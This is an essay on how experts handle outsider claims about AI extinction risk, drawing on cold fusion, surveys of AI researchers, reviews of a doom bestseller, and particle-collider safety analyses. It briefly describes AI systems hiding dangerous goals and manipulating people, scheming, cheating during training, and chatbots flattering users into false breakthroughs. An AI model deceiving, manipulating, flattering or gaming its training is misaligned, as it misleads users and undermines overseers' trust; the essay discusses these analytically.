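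Häggström cites two preliminary studies that suggest attention to existential risk spills over into AI ethics. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the burst of publicity about existential risk in spring 2023, though too much else was happening in AI to say what caused this. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered safety concerns showed more support for tackling ethics problems. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with the safety side, doesn't consider either study conclusive. Both are still better evidence than the confident assertions they contradict.

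Häggström also complains that critics rarely explain what is wrong with the arguments for existential risk, but Richards and colleagues do, and their checkpoints are a serious argument. The main question is whether people would notice a checkpoint in time. Häggström points out that a system with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them until it was strong enough to win, and that it could manipulate people into doing its physical work long before anyone had automated the economy. Richards and colleagues would treat manipulation as a present problem, much as companies do when they train staff to spot phishing emails.

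Both studies concern public attention, which may grow, but an expert's time is fixed. Someone who tests hospital software for racial bias therefore has a good reason not to spend an afternoon on a 40-page alignment proposal, whether or not talk of extinction distracts the public, and she would have the same reason if the proposal were about curing cancer.

### The reputation trap

Experts also avoid some subjects because their colleagues do. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) uses cold fusion to explain how this works. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed, and within months the subject was disreputable.

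Price calls what followed a "reputation trap". Scientists outside the trap won't look at new evidence because colleagues might think less of them, and those inside can't argue their way out because they have already lost the respect they would need to be heard. In Price's view, the reasoning is also circular. Scientists ignore new results because they "know" cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they "know" this because the early replications failed. But a failed replication is only provisional evidence, and new results could overturn it.

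Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, retell a story from the physicist David Goodstein. In December 1993 his friend Francesco Scaramuzzi told a seminar of the physics faculty in Rome that new experiments had answered each of the main criticisms of the 1989 work. The professors listened politely. As far as Goodstein could tell, they took away only the sad impression that a fine scientist still hadn't given up his obsession.

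AI risk was once in a milder version of the same trap. A former researcher at a large technology company's AI laboratory recalled on LessWrong that bringing up the safety of human-level AI was a faux pas, even over lunch, because it distracted people, implied that their work was harmful and made the speaker sound like "one of those LessWrong people". In 2012 Price told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the topics they wanted a new Cambridge centre to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered. They decided to use Cambridge's reputation, and their supporters', to counter that impression. These founders spoke up because experts' attention lends credibility, which is also why some experts keep quiet.

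When experts avoid a subject for fear of their colleagues, their silence is weak evidence that anyone has examined the arguments and rejected them. Suppose an author sends a proposal to 40 experts. Each opens one in 20 such texts, and those who open one reply to 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. If all 40 stay silent, the odds that the proposal is bad rise by a factor of about 2.3. If the subject has a bad reputation and each expert opens only one in 200, silence from all 40 raises the odds by only about 8%. The proposal is probably still bad, because most are, but the silence is almost no evidence of that, and it certainly doesn't show that the experts have no answer to the proposal.

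In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) worries most about warnings of catastrophe, because wrongly dismissing one can do much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. He puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set such a risk aside, as a criminal court puts it on the prosecution. He says people avoid meeting that burden by losing respect for the messenger because they dislike the message, or by attacking the messenger's motives. Nature's 2023 editorial, for example, compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and suggested that it suited technology companies.

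Price would disregard attacks on motives unless the motives affect the credibility of the advice. By that standard, the conflict of interest that Jecker and colleagues describe is a fair reason to discount a chief executive's warning, but a poor reason to ignore an argument that anyone can check, especially when its author has no AI company.

Cold fusion is an awkward example for Price, though. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) objected that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce, an objection based on physics rather than reputation. Price was also impressed in 2015 by the evidence for Andrea Rossi, an engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, but his hopes were disappointed. Rossi's financial backers later refused to pay an $89 million success fee, Rossi sued them and then settled, and a demonstration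 in Stockholm also failed to convince Price. Physicists who had ignored Rossi had saved some time and effort.

Price would object that reckless driving is reckless even if nobody gets hurt. He thinks critics of cold fusion were reckless if they never considered the consequences of being wrong. He still expects the wider field to become respectable, and some of the team behind *Gatekeeping* work in it. But he accepts that reputation traps usually serve science well, and he isn't sure how to remove the harmful ones without "opening the floodgates".

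His argument also depends on false alarms wasting little time. They waste fairly little when experts are deciding whether to look into a *subject*, since a few experts can do it and everyone else can use their findings. But reading 200 proposals a year at three hours each would take a researcher 600 hours, so the reputation trap gives the researcher little reason to open this particular email.

Price has two suggestions that would take a busy expert hardly any time. One is to watch colleagues who are closer to the evidence, and to think again if they start to change their minds. Hinton and Bengio gave machine-learning researchers a very clear signal of this kind when they signed the 2023 statement. The other is to stop using words like "crank" and "crackpot", which express contempt and are easy to repeat for people who can't judge the science. (Baez's Crackpot Index would need a new name.)

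### A field with few outside critics

Goodstein also described what shunning did to cold fusion research. Refereed journals almost never published it, so it did not get the usual scrutiny. The researchers felt under siege and avoided criticising one another. As a result, he wrote, "crackpots flourish".

According to Transformer, the separate research community that grew up around AI safety's forums is small, and many of its donors have strong ties to effective altruism. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have close friends or partners in their own offices or at the companies building the AI systems.

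Sociologists call such a group an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how this one sustains itself through forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job building language models because of what she has read, and spends her evenings on safety papers posted to the same forums. She could do much of this without meeting an informed critic. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Ahmed and colleagues also found that a fairly small group has outsized influence on policy.

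The most concrete harm from this isolation is duplicated work. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older academic field concerned with text and speech, complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. The newcomers don't engage much with mainstream academic venues, so they tend to "reinvent" existing methods that someone who knew the older literature could have told them about in one conversation.

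Shared assumptions may do more harm, but they're harder to measure. Transformer quotes critics of research on "scheming", where an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, and the critics fear that such authors will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The critics compare this to mistakes researchers made 50 years ago when teaching language to apes. They want better evidence for the risk because they take it seriously.

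AI safety differs from cold fusion in two ways. First, people in the field argue with each other constantly, and Transformer credits their forums with detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues. But people who argue constantly can still share a premise that an outsider would question. Second, cold fusion ran short of funds when scientists ignored it, but AI safety has money and influence, so it still advises governments when experts ignore it, with less scrutiny than it should have.

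Academics probably caused a good deal of this separation at the start by ignoring the field. For years most of them considered alignment a fringe topic, and US federal funding agencies still have little interest in it, so people who wanted to work on it had to find employers and funding elsewhere.

But the community also chose to keep to itself, partly for speed. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years won't want to wait months for a journal. Working with familiar people is faster too. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it's "just so much easier" to work with someone he already knows, because he would have to vet a random person from the internet. Universities couldn't have done all of this research anyway, because they can't afford to train the largest models and companies don't give outsiders full access to theirs.

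Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, yet the separate institutions remain. The separation should have faded as academics became interested if their silence was its main cause. Its persistence suggests that silence did more to create the divide than to maintain it, although institutions often outlive the reasons for founding them.

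Some of the silence may be unintentional. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts about the similar divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They said the obstacle was access to knowledge and people, not disagreement about what matters. One said it was hard to connect specialists in human-centred AI with people interested in the field. Researchers who don't know whom to ask, or whose fields use different words for the same idea, can seem to be ignoring each other on purpose.

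A researcher can't do much about the field's isolation by answering strangers' emails. Outside criticism helps most when it concerns work that many people build on, such as Carlsmith's report or a popular interpretability method. Ignoring that work adds to the isolation far more than ignoring an unknown author's proposal, which has almost no effect on the field, though the author may mind a great deal.

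### The author who hears nothing

One author wrote on LessWrong that they had been working with a language model on a theory combining ideas from several fields when they came across a post warning that many such projects only seem promising because the model flatters its user. The description closely matched their project, and they felt "crushed and humiliated". But they believed that the ideas were their own and that the model had only helped to organise them, so they half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply and carried on with a constant sense of dread.

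They wrote to experts and never heard back. They were understanding, and supposed the experts were swamped with nonsense that looked just like their own work. They didn't want to post their ideas publicly in case the ideas were good. Eventually they decided that the only way to free themselves was to write a paper for peer review, because reviewers would be obliged to evaluate it in good faith.

This account doesn't show whether the theory was any good. The author couldn't tell either, because an expert who didn't reply might have thought it was wrong or might never have opened it. In this case the silence didn't save experts' time overall, because an editor and perhaps several reviewers would have to read a whole paper, when one expert might have needed to read only a few pages.

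Submitting a paper to a journal may not get experts to respond to it either, because editors can reject it without sending it to reviewers. Price reports that a journal declined to send out for review a paper in which two Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for Rossi's results, and that arXiv refused to post it.

A modest author with a decent idea may also take silence as a rejection and give up, while someone convinced that they have solved the problem will keep writing to other professors. The LessWrong author similarly argued that the people who most need public warnings are the least likely to listen to them, and that some people with sensible ideas may stop work because of them.

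### When silence is defensible

There are so many texts that an expert needs little justification for leaving any one of them unread. But not responding to a text is easier to defend in some cases than in others.

Ignoring a text is easiest when it has failed a fair screen, a check that the expert applies to everyone and that would also count against a professor. She doesn't owe each rejected author an explanation, but she could publish her criteria so that authors can guess why their texts failed.

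She can also stay silent if someone has already answered the claim in public, as long as the author could reasonably find the answer. But she should check whether the text responds to that answer. The physicists in Rome knew the standard objections to cold fusion, but the man they were listening to said he had answered them. If a proposal explains on page 2 why the usual objection fails, she should read that page before relying on the objection.

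Sometimes answering a claim would mainly spread it. Suppose 50 people have read a false and harmful post, and an expert with 50,000 followers refutes it. If all the followers read the refutation and it convinces 99% of them, the other 500 may now believe something they would never have heard of, which is ten times the number who had read the post. This is a reason not to answer in public, but a private email to someone who already believes the claim wouldn't spread it. The reason also no longer applies once the claim is famous, because refusing to review a bestseller won't keep it obscure and will leave its readers with only the author's side.

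## Answering briefly

A researcher who doesn't want to ignore the 40-page proposal can spend ten minutes on a reply. Experts also answer briefly when they fill in a questionnaire, write a magazine article, review a book or publish a standard reply they can send to anyone. All of these save time, but readers tend to read more into them than the expert meant.

### Kruel's questionnaire

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user with no academic post, began emailing researchers about AI risk. In his template, reproduced in *Interview series on risks from AI*, he said he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate "academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". He asked when machines would match humans, how likely they were to make themselves vastly superhuman soon afterwards, and how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction. The interviews ran until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's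 AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020).

Kruel said on the forum that he had written to more than 400 people. The published series includes 36 of them. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but also the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier. Kruel wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who never replied. Kruel said that many of the others told him, in effect, to come back when he knew enough to ask intelligent questions.

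Those who did answer disagreed sharply about self-improvement. Nils Nilsson, another of the field's founders, gave a 90% chance that a human-level AI would become vastly superhuman within five years. Pat Hayes put the chance at zero because nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification, and Peter Bentley of University College London (UCL) called the question "rather silly". They were closer on extinction. Nilsson gave it a 0.01% chance this century, Hector Levesque said the probability was low, and Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. David Plaisted had long been surprised that people weren't more concerned, but he wasn't worried either, because AI still seemed so difficult.

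LessWrong's readers argued about whether any of this was evidence. One pointed out in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that, apart from Nilsson, the four researchers in that instalment didn't seem to know Steve Omohundro's paper on instrumental convergence. Another complained that Omohundro's paper contained no numbers. A third, commenting on a different instalment, thought people who build narrow systems had no special authority on general ones.

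The questions were part of the trouble. "Human-level intelligence" meant different things to different people, and a commenter, apparently Paul Christiano, warned that loaded questions could make researchers less receptive to serious arguments later. Nilsson handled this well by answering a question he had already written about instead of Kruel's. He gave even odds that machines would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people by 2050. In later emails, Kruel dropped the phrase "human-level intelligence" and asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

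Even Nilsson's answers needed a follow-up. Together they imply about an 80% chance of superhuman AI this century. If his 0.01% was an overall figure, he must have put the chance that such an AI would wipe us out at about one in 8,000. We can't tell from his probabilities alone whether he had a good reason for this or was picturing machines that do jobs and nothing else, as one reader suggested.

The interviews are decent evidence of how much academics knew and worried about the subject, which is what Kruel set out to measure, but poor evidence of how large the risk is. Plaisted had decades of experience of how hard AI is, but people can't evaluate arguments they haven't encountered. This applies to the alarming answers as much as the reassuring ones. When one reader praised the "sanity level" of Nilsson's reply, another remarked that this seemed to mean Nilsson agreed with them.

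Some interviewees read the comments. "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," one told Kruel, and another joked that the comments might put them off posting anything. People who want experts to engage shouldn't make it this unpleasant for the few who do.

### Etzioni's survey

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, answered Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a short article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

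His evidence was a one-question survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main AI association sent it to 193 of its fellows, and 80 replied. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when we would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

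Of the 80 fellows, 74 thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come, so very few agreed with people who called it imminent. But Etzioni didn't ask whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000 and looked forward to it.

Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who chose a later date saw no threat. Stuart Russell was one of those people. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe objected that by this logic we should ignore catastrophic risks from climate change too. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being near, so Etzioni had mostly refuted a claim that Bostrom's book doesn't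 make.

Their reply was much better, but it also relied on little data. Bostrom had polled the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, say that only 29 of the 100 answered, so "more than half" could be 15 people. On average, the 29 gave an 8% chance of an existential catastrophe and a further 13% chance of a less extreme bad outcome. The better-known estimate, about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, comes from pooling their answers with those of three other groups, the largest of which had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted.

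Sceptics may also have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who hadn't replied and got three more answers, far too few to show what the rest thought.

Etzioni responded in November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that everyone agreed on using data to assess the risk. He wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences. He didn't address the complaint that his question couldn't support his conclusion.

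Etzioni's own view seems to have been milder than the headline. He told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about the danger on a scale of 50 to 100 years. In a later article, summarised in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he listed warning signs that human-level AI was getting close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. That list was a far better short answer, because readers can check whether the signs have appeared.

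### What researchers have said since

Other researchers did ask about danger. In a survey from the same year, summarised in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), machine-learning researchers gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks more priority, and 12% wanted less. In a different survey in 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the median chance was 2%.

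*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey in that series, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and the median was 5% or 10%. The typical estimate of the danger had therefore hardly changed since 2016. But researchers now expected machines to surpass people much sooner. In 2016 and 2022, their combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047.

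These are also quick answers from people who mostly haven't studied the subject. Grace, in *FAQ*, reports that respondents who had given it little or very little thought had the same 5% median as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't inflate the result by volunteering, but it may also mean that 5% is just what people write when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out. Grace treats the numbers as rough guesses that are still useful because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

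An expert who has to give a number can say what it depends on. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that, by 2100, AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The two figures show readers that the experts think the risk depends on the speed of progress, which a single number would have hidden.

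### Answers to a bestseller

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. A month later, Karanam contrasted the book's title with a survey she had worked on at UCL, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The team had asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, and 3% named existential risk.

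This repeats Etzioni's mistake. If a survey asked homeowners for their single greatest worry, few would say fire, but most insure their houses against it. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is happening now. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which gives the full results, does show that researchers have many different worries and that the public debate represents them badly. It doesn't show how many researchers think the book is wrong, and Karanam doesn't discuss the book's argument.

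In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make several points about the book's argument. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics, they say, tell them that their work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the book being wrong. That is a reason to check their points carefully.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted from evolution that humans would love ice cream, and that AI training will produce equally unpredictable goals. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, directly adjusts every connection. They think a better comparison is a child raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest, who will predictably grow up to condemn it too. This is the best part of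 the review because it explains what is wrong with a premise of the argument. It doesn't settle the matter, since training does sometimes teach a system to cheat, as the reviewers accept.

The book also claims that engineers will get only one try, because there will be no second chance with a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues answer that power comes in degrees. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, when people can find and fix problems. The disagreement depends on whether the problems in that stage resemble the later ones. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the review thought they might not, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems.

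Their third reply is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI systems behaving badly, such as the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as signs of alien drives. The reviewers point out that Hitler was human, so these drives are human ones, and that such behaviour is rare. This counts against calling the drives alien, but most of the danger remains because, as another commenter noted, a superintelligent *human* with selfish goals could also be a disaster.

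Barnett and colleagues also criticise Yudkowsky and Soares themselves, saying that they failed to foresee language models and always reinterpret their theory to fit new evidence. If true, that's a fair reason to trust their forecasts less, but it can't show which step of the argument fails. The reviewers also call the method "more theology than science", meaning that it is untestable, relies on parables and describes idealised beings that don't exist. The complaint about testing is a real objection, but the reviewers had already made it at length, and the word "theology" adds only an insult.

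Expert agreement should be sorted the same way. In Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger said he thinks the end of humanity is more likely than not on the current path. The interviewer wrote that no one had yet shown him how it would happen. Krueger's estimate is evidence that an informed person is very worried, but it is no more help than Karanam's 3% in judging whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training.

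### One reply for many authors

In 2025 a LessWrong user wrote a reply to everyone who thinks a chatbot has helped them make a scientific breakthrough, explaining that the breakthrough probably isn't real and how to check. The user advises them to start by deciding how they will react to a bad verdict and then showing the project to a leading model they haven't discussed it with, because a model that has been encouraging them for weeks is a poor judge of their work.

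The writer should then test the breakthrough scientifically by stating a specific, quantitative hypothesis, designing an experiment that could prove it false, publicly registering its predictions, and running the experiment. After that, they can approach people in the field.

Commenters objected that a lot of good science would fail these tests. Astronomers survey the sky without a hypothesis, engineers build better instruments, and theorists find simpler explanations for known results or propose experiments for others to run. One commenter cited Darwin, whose theory mostly explained what naturalists had already seen. Another worried that readers would feel the standards were meant to win an argument against them. He preferred to ask whether authors know the state of the art in the field they claim to have advanced, and whether they have worked to make the idea useful to other scientists.

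The post's author largely agreed but didn't want to list the exceptions, because people fooled by a chatbot would assume they were an exception. He had in mind texts so confused that they add quantities in different units, such as a level of "meaningness" and the number of seconds since the Big Bang.

Both sides are right about different texts, and a small change to the post would satisfy most of the critics. It could present its tests as the quickest way to get an expert's attention, and drop the claim that they determine what qualifies as science. Even the commenter who objected most strongly said that a registered, successful experiment is a great way to convince scientists without much work on *their* part.

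The experimental test is too strict for many alignment proposals, for the same reason that Baez's demand for testable predictions is. Other advice from the comments applies to any field. One commenter recommended asking a model to search for earlier work on an idea rather than asking whether the idea is new, because models answer yes to that question far too often. Another, who reviews conference papers, often sees correct results that nobody has a reason to care about.

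A standard reply also makes a claim only about most of the people who receive it. Its author hasn't read the recipient's text, so the recipient can decide that it applies to everyone else, as the writer who felt "crushed and humiliated" did. The expert can make that harder by adding one sentence to the link to explain which test the proposal fails and on which page.

### How short answers go wrong

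Experts in a hurry tend to answer the version of a claim they have heard most often. Kruel asked Bentley about extinction from badly designed AI, and Bentley replied that a machine was extremely unlikely to become "self aware" and take over the world as in the movies. Kruel hadn't mentioned self-awareness. Experts can guard against this by copying out the sentence they are answering and checking that their reply contradicts it.

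A short answer can also start a long exchange. Suppose each reply takes 15 minutes and has a four-in-five chance of getting a response. If the researcher always answers, she will write an average of five replies to each author, so 20 authors will take her 25 hours instead of the five she had planned. She can stop at any point, but an author whose last email went unanswered may conclude that she had no answer. A careless reply makes the problem worse by raising new questions, as a physicist's did in 1999 when he dismissed one fear about a particle collider and mentioned another.

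Finally, other people may quote a short answer as a verdict. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, told readers in *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI* that Kruel's interviews with two researchers had "helped dispel some concerns and misconceptions about AI". The two had answered a stranger's emailed questions, which is far less than an investigation. Authors do this too, and can easily present a polite "interesting idea, good luck with it" as a professor's endorsement in their next cover email.

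### What a good short answer contains

The researcher might send the stranger something like this:

> I read only your summary and pages 1 to 9. On page 7 you assume that a system will become honest if its designers reward honest answers. Systems often find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted, so I don't think the later steps follow. I would look again if an experiment showed that a system trained your way admitted its mistakes even when hiding them would have scored better. I'm afraid I can't correspond further unless you have a result like that.

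If the expert says what she read, her reply is harder to misuse. The author can't honestly claim that she checked all 40 pages, and she hasn't implied anything about the decision theory on page 12.

The expert names the *first* step that fails because everything after it depends on it. A list of nine faults would take longer to write, and the author would probably answer the weakest one. If she found no mistake but saw nothing new, she should say so and name the earlier work. If she stopped reading because the text was unclear, she can point to the first sentence she couldn't understand.

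Experts most often leave out what would change their minds, which is the most useful part of an answer for a serious author. With it, the author can judge which replies would be worth sending and which would waste everyone's time. It's also a check on the expert, because if she can't think of anything that would change her answer, she should either have a proof that the proposal fails or admit that she is relying on the poor record of similar proposals.

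The last sentence limits the correspondence from the start. An author who knows that only an experimental result will get a second reply has no reason to take silence as an admission of defeat, and the expert can ignore later emails without guilt.

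## Engaging in depth

Specialists have spent weeks on some worries and theories from outside the usual academic channels, and have argued about others for years. Four such efforts concerned particle colliders, a theory of rational choice, a model of machines that are uncertain about what people want, and forecasts of AI progress. They differed greatly in how much work they took and how much anyone learned from them.

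### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Scientific American published a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, who feared that a collider due to open at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, Wilczek added, apparently as an afterthought, that the collider might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical new form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety soon spread through the media.

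Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth physicist then wrote a full review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which considered three possible catastrophes at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). A black hole might swallow the Earth, a strangelet might convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or a collision might tip empty space into a different state, with the destruction spreading at the speed of light.

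They first cleared up a misunderstanding about energy. RHIC's collisions would have more total energy than those of any existing accelerator, but hitting a fastball involves even more. Energy can trigger something exotic only if it is concentrated in a tiny volume, and other accelerators had already produced more energetic collisions between individual particles.

A strangelet disaster would require four things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last for a while, a collision would have to produce one, and the lump would need a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei repel a positive one. Theory suggested each was unlikely. But physicists couldn't calculate the properties of strange matter very precisely, so Jaffe and colleagues also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally.

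Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays strike iron nuclei on the Moon's surface about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times in the Moon's 5-billion-year history. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, fewer than occur on the Moon in four seconds. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

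The match isn't exact. To reproduce RHIC's conditions, a cosmic ray needs about 2,000 times as much energy as the ones in that count. The review's formula implies that iron nuclei with that much energy are about 400,000 times rarer, which still leaves the Moon with about 100 billion times as many collisions as RHIC. But RHIC collides gold, and nuclei that heavy are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays.

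Speed is a more serious difference. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates keeps moving very fast and may break up when it hits other nuclei. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motion cancels, which could leave a new particle almost at rest. Three other physicists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space instead of those that hit the Moon. A dangerous strangelet from one of these collisions would end up in a new star and convert it into strange matter, in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so such strangelets must be extremely rare.

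Other people got around this argument too, by suggesting that a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before it reached a star. Dar and colleagues conceded in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that someone can always invent a special assumption that defeats the argument. Jaffe and colleagues also wrote that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". They added that these assumptions only remove one source of reassurance and don't make a disaster more likely, and they saw no reason to delay the collider.

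### Why the argument needed white dwarfs

Wilczek's argument against black holes held up less well. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how advances in string theory later undermined its assumptions. If space has extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger over tiny distances than physicists had thought. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN was building near Geneva, might then make microscopic black holes. Some physicists hoped it would, because that would be evidence for extra dimensions. They expected the black holes to evaporate immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had seen a black hole do this.

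The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore asked what would happen if the black holes *didn't* evaporate. Their argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008) goes roughly like this:

1. The Earth would stop an electrically charged black hole. If cosmic rays could make stable charged ones, the Earth would have been collecting them for billions of years, and it's still here. Only neutral black holes remain a worry.
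2. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the Earth. One made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that the LHC's neutral black holes would be safe.
3. In some versions of the theory, a trapped black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first.
4. In the versions where it would grow faster, white dwarfs should have disappeared. A white dwarf is a dead star with roughly the mass of the Sun packed into the size of the Earth, so it's dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, which would then consume it much sooner than one would consume the Earth. But astronomers know of white dwarfs that have lasted for billions of years.

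So a black hole from the LHC would either grow too slowly to matter or depend on a theory that the existence of old white dwarfs rules out. Neutron stars, which are even denser, provide a second check. *Black Holes at the LHC* (2008) points out that cosmic rays should make the same black holes in all these stars, so these stars would be in at least as much danger as the Earth.

Another reason distant stars are better evidence is that astronomers could notice if white dwarfs were missing. By contrast, nobody survives to record the destruction of their own planet, so everyone who looks will find their planet intact, however common such disasters are.

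This problem is worst for the fear about empty space. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had calculated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But if one of the 10⁴⁷ had caused such a disaster, nobody would be alive to calculate the risk. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this by considering when planets formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached them, and the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that natural disasters of this kind happen less than about once in a billion years, and a collider adds very little to the number of natural collisions.

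CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) found no basis for concern. Wagner wasn't reassured and sued in Hawaii that year to stop the LHC, but the court dismissed the case. The work was more useful to other physicists. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov did the same kind of analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. They could start from published steps and check which still held at the higher energy.

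### How much comfort a tiny number gives

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to some of the reassurance about RHIC. Dar and colleagues had put the risk of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million. With 6 billion people on Earth, a risk that size amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. The most conservative bound in the Brookhaven review allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. Kent calculated that a risk limit consistent with ordinary radiation safety would be around 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even without counting future generations.

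These figures are upper limits, so Kent hadn't shown that the risk was that high. Jaffe and colleagues also relied mainly on theory, and said they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. But Kent's criticism is fair against anyone who presented the cosmic-ray bounds alone as sufficient. Specialists in heavy nuclei can estimate a probability well without being especially good at judging whether it is low enough.

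Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the LHC as a test case for the problem that mistakes in a proof cause for estimates of very small risks. The number an expert calculates holds only *if the calculation is sound*, so the full probability is

*P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)*

Physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 arguments of this kind has a fatal flaw, and that the chance of disaster is one in a million when it does. The overall risk is then about one in a billion, which is 10³¹ times Mangano's figure. The overall risk would still be about one in a billion if he had said 10⁻²⁰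 or 10⁻⁶⁰.

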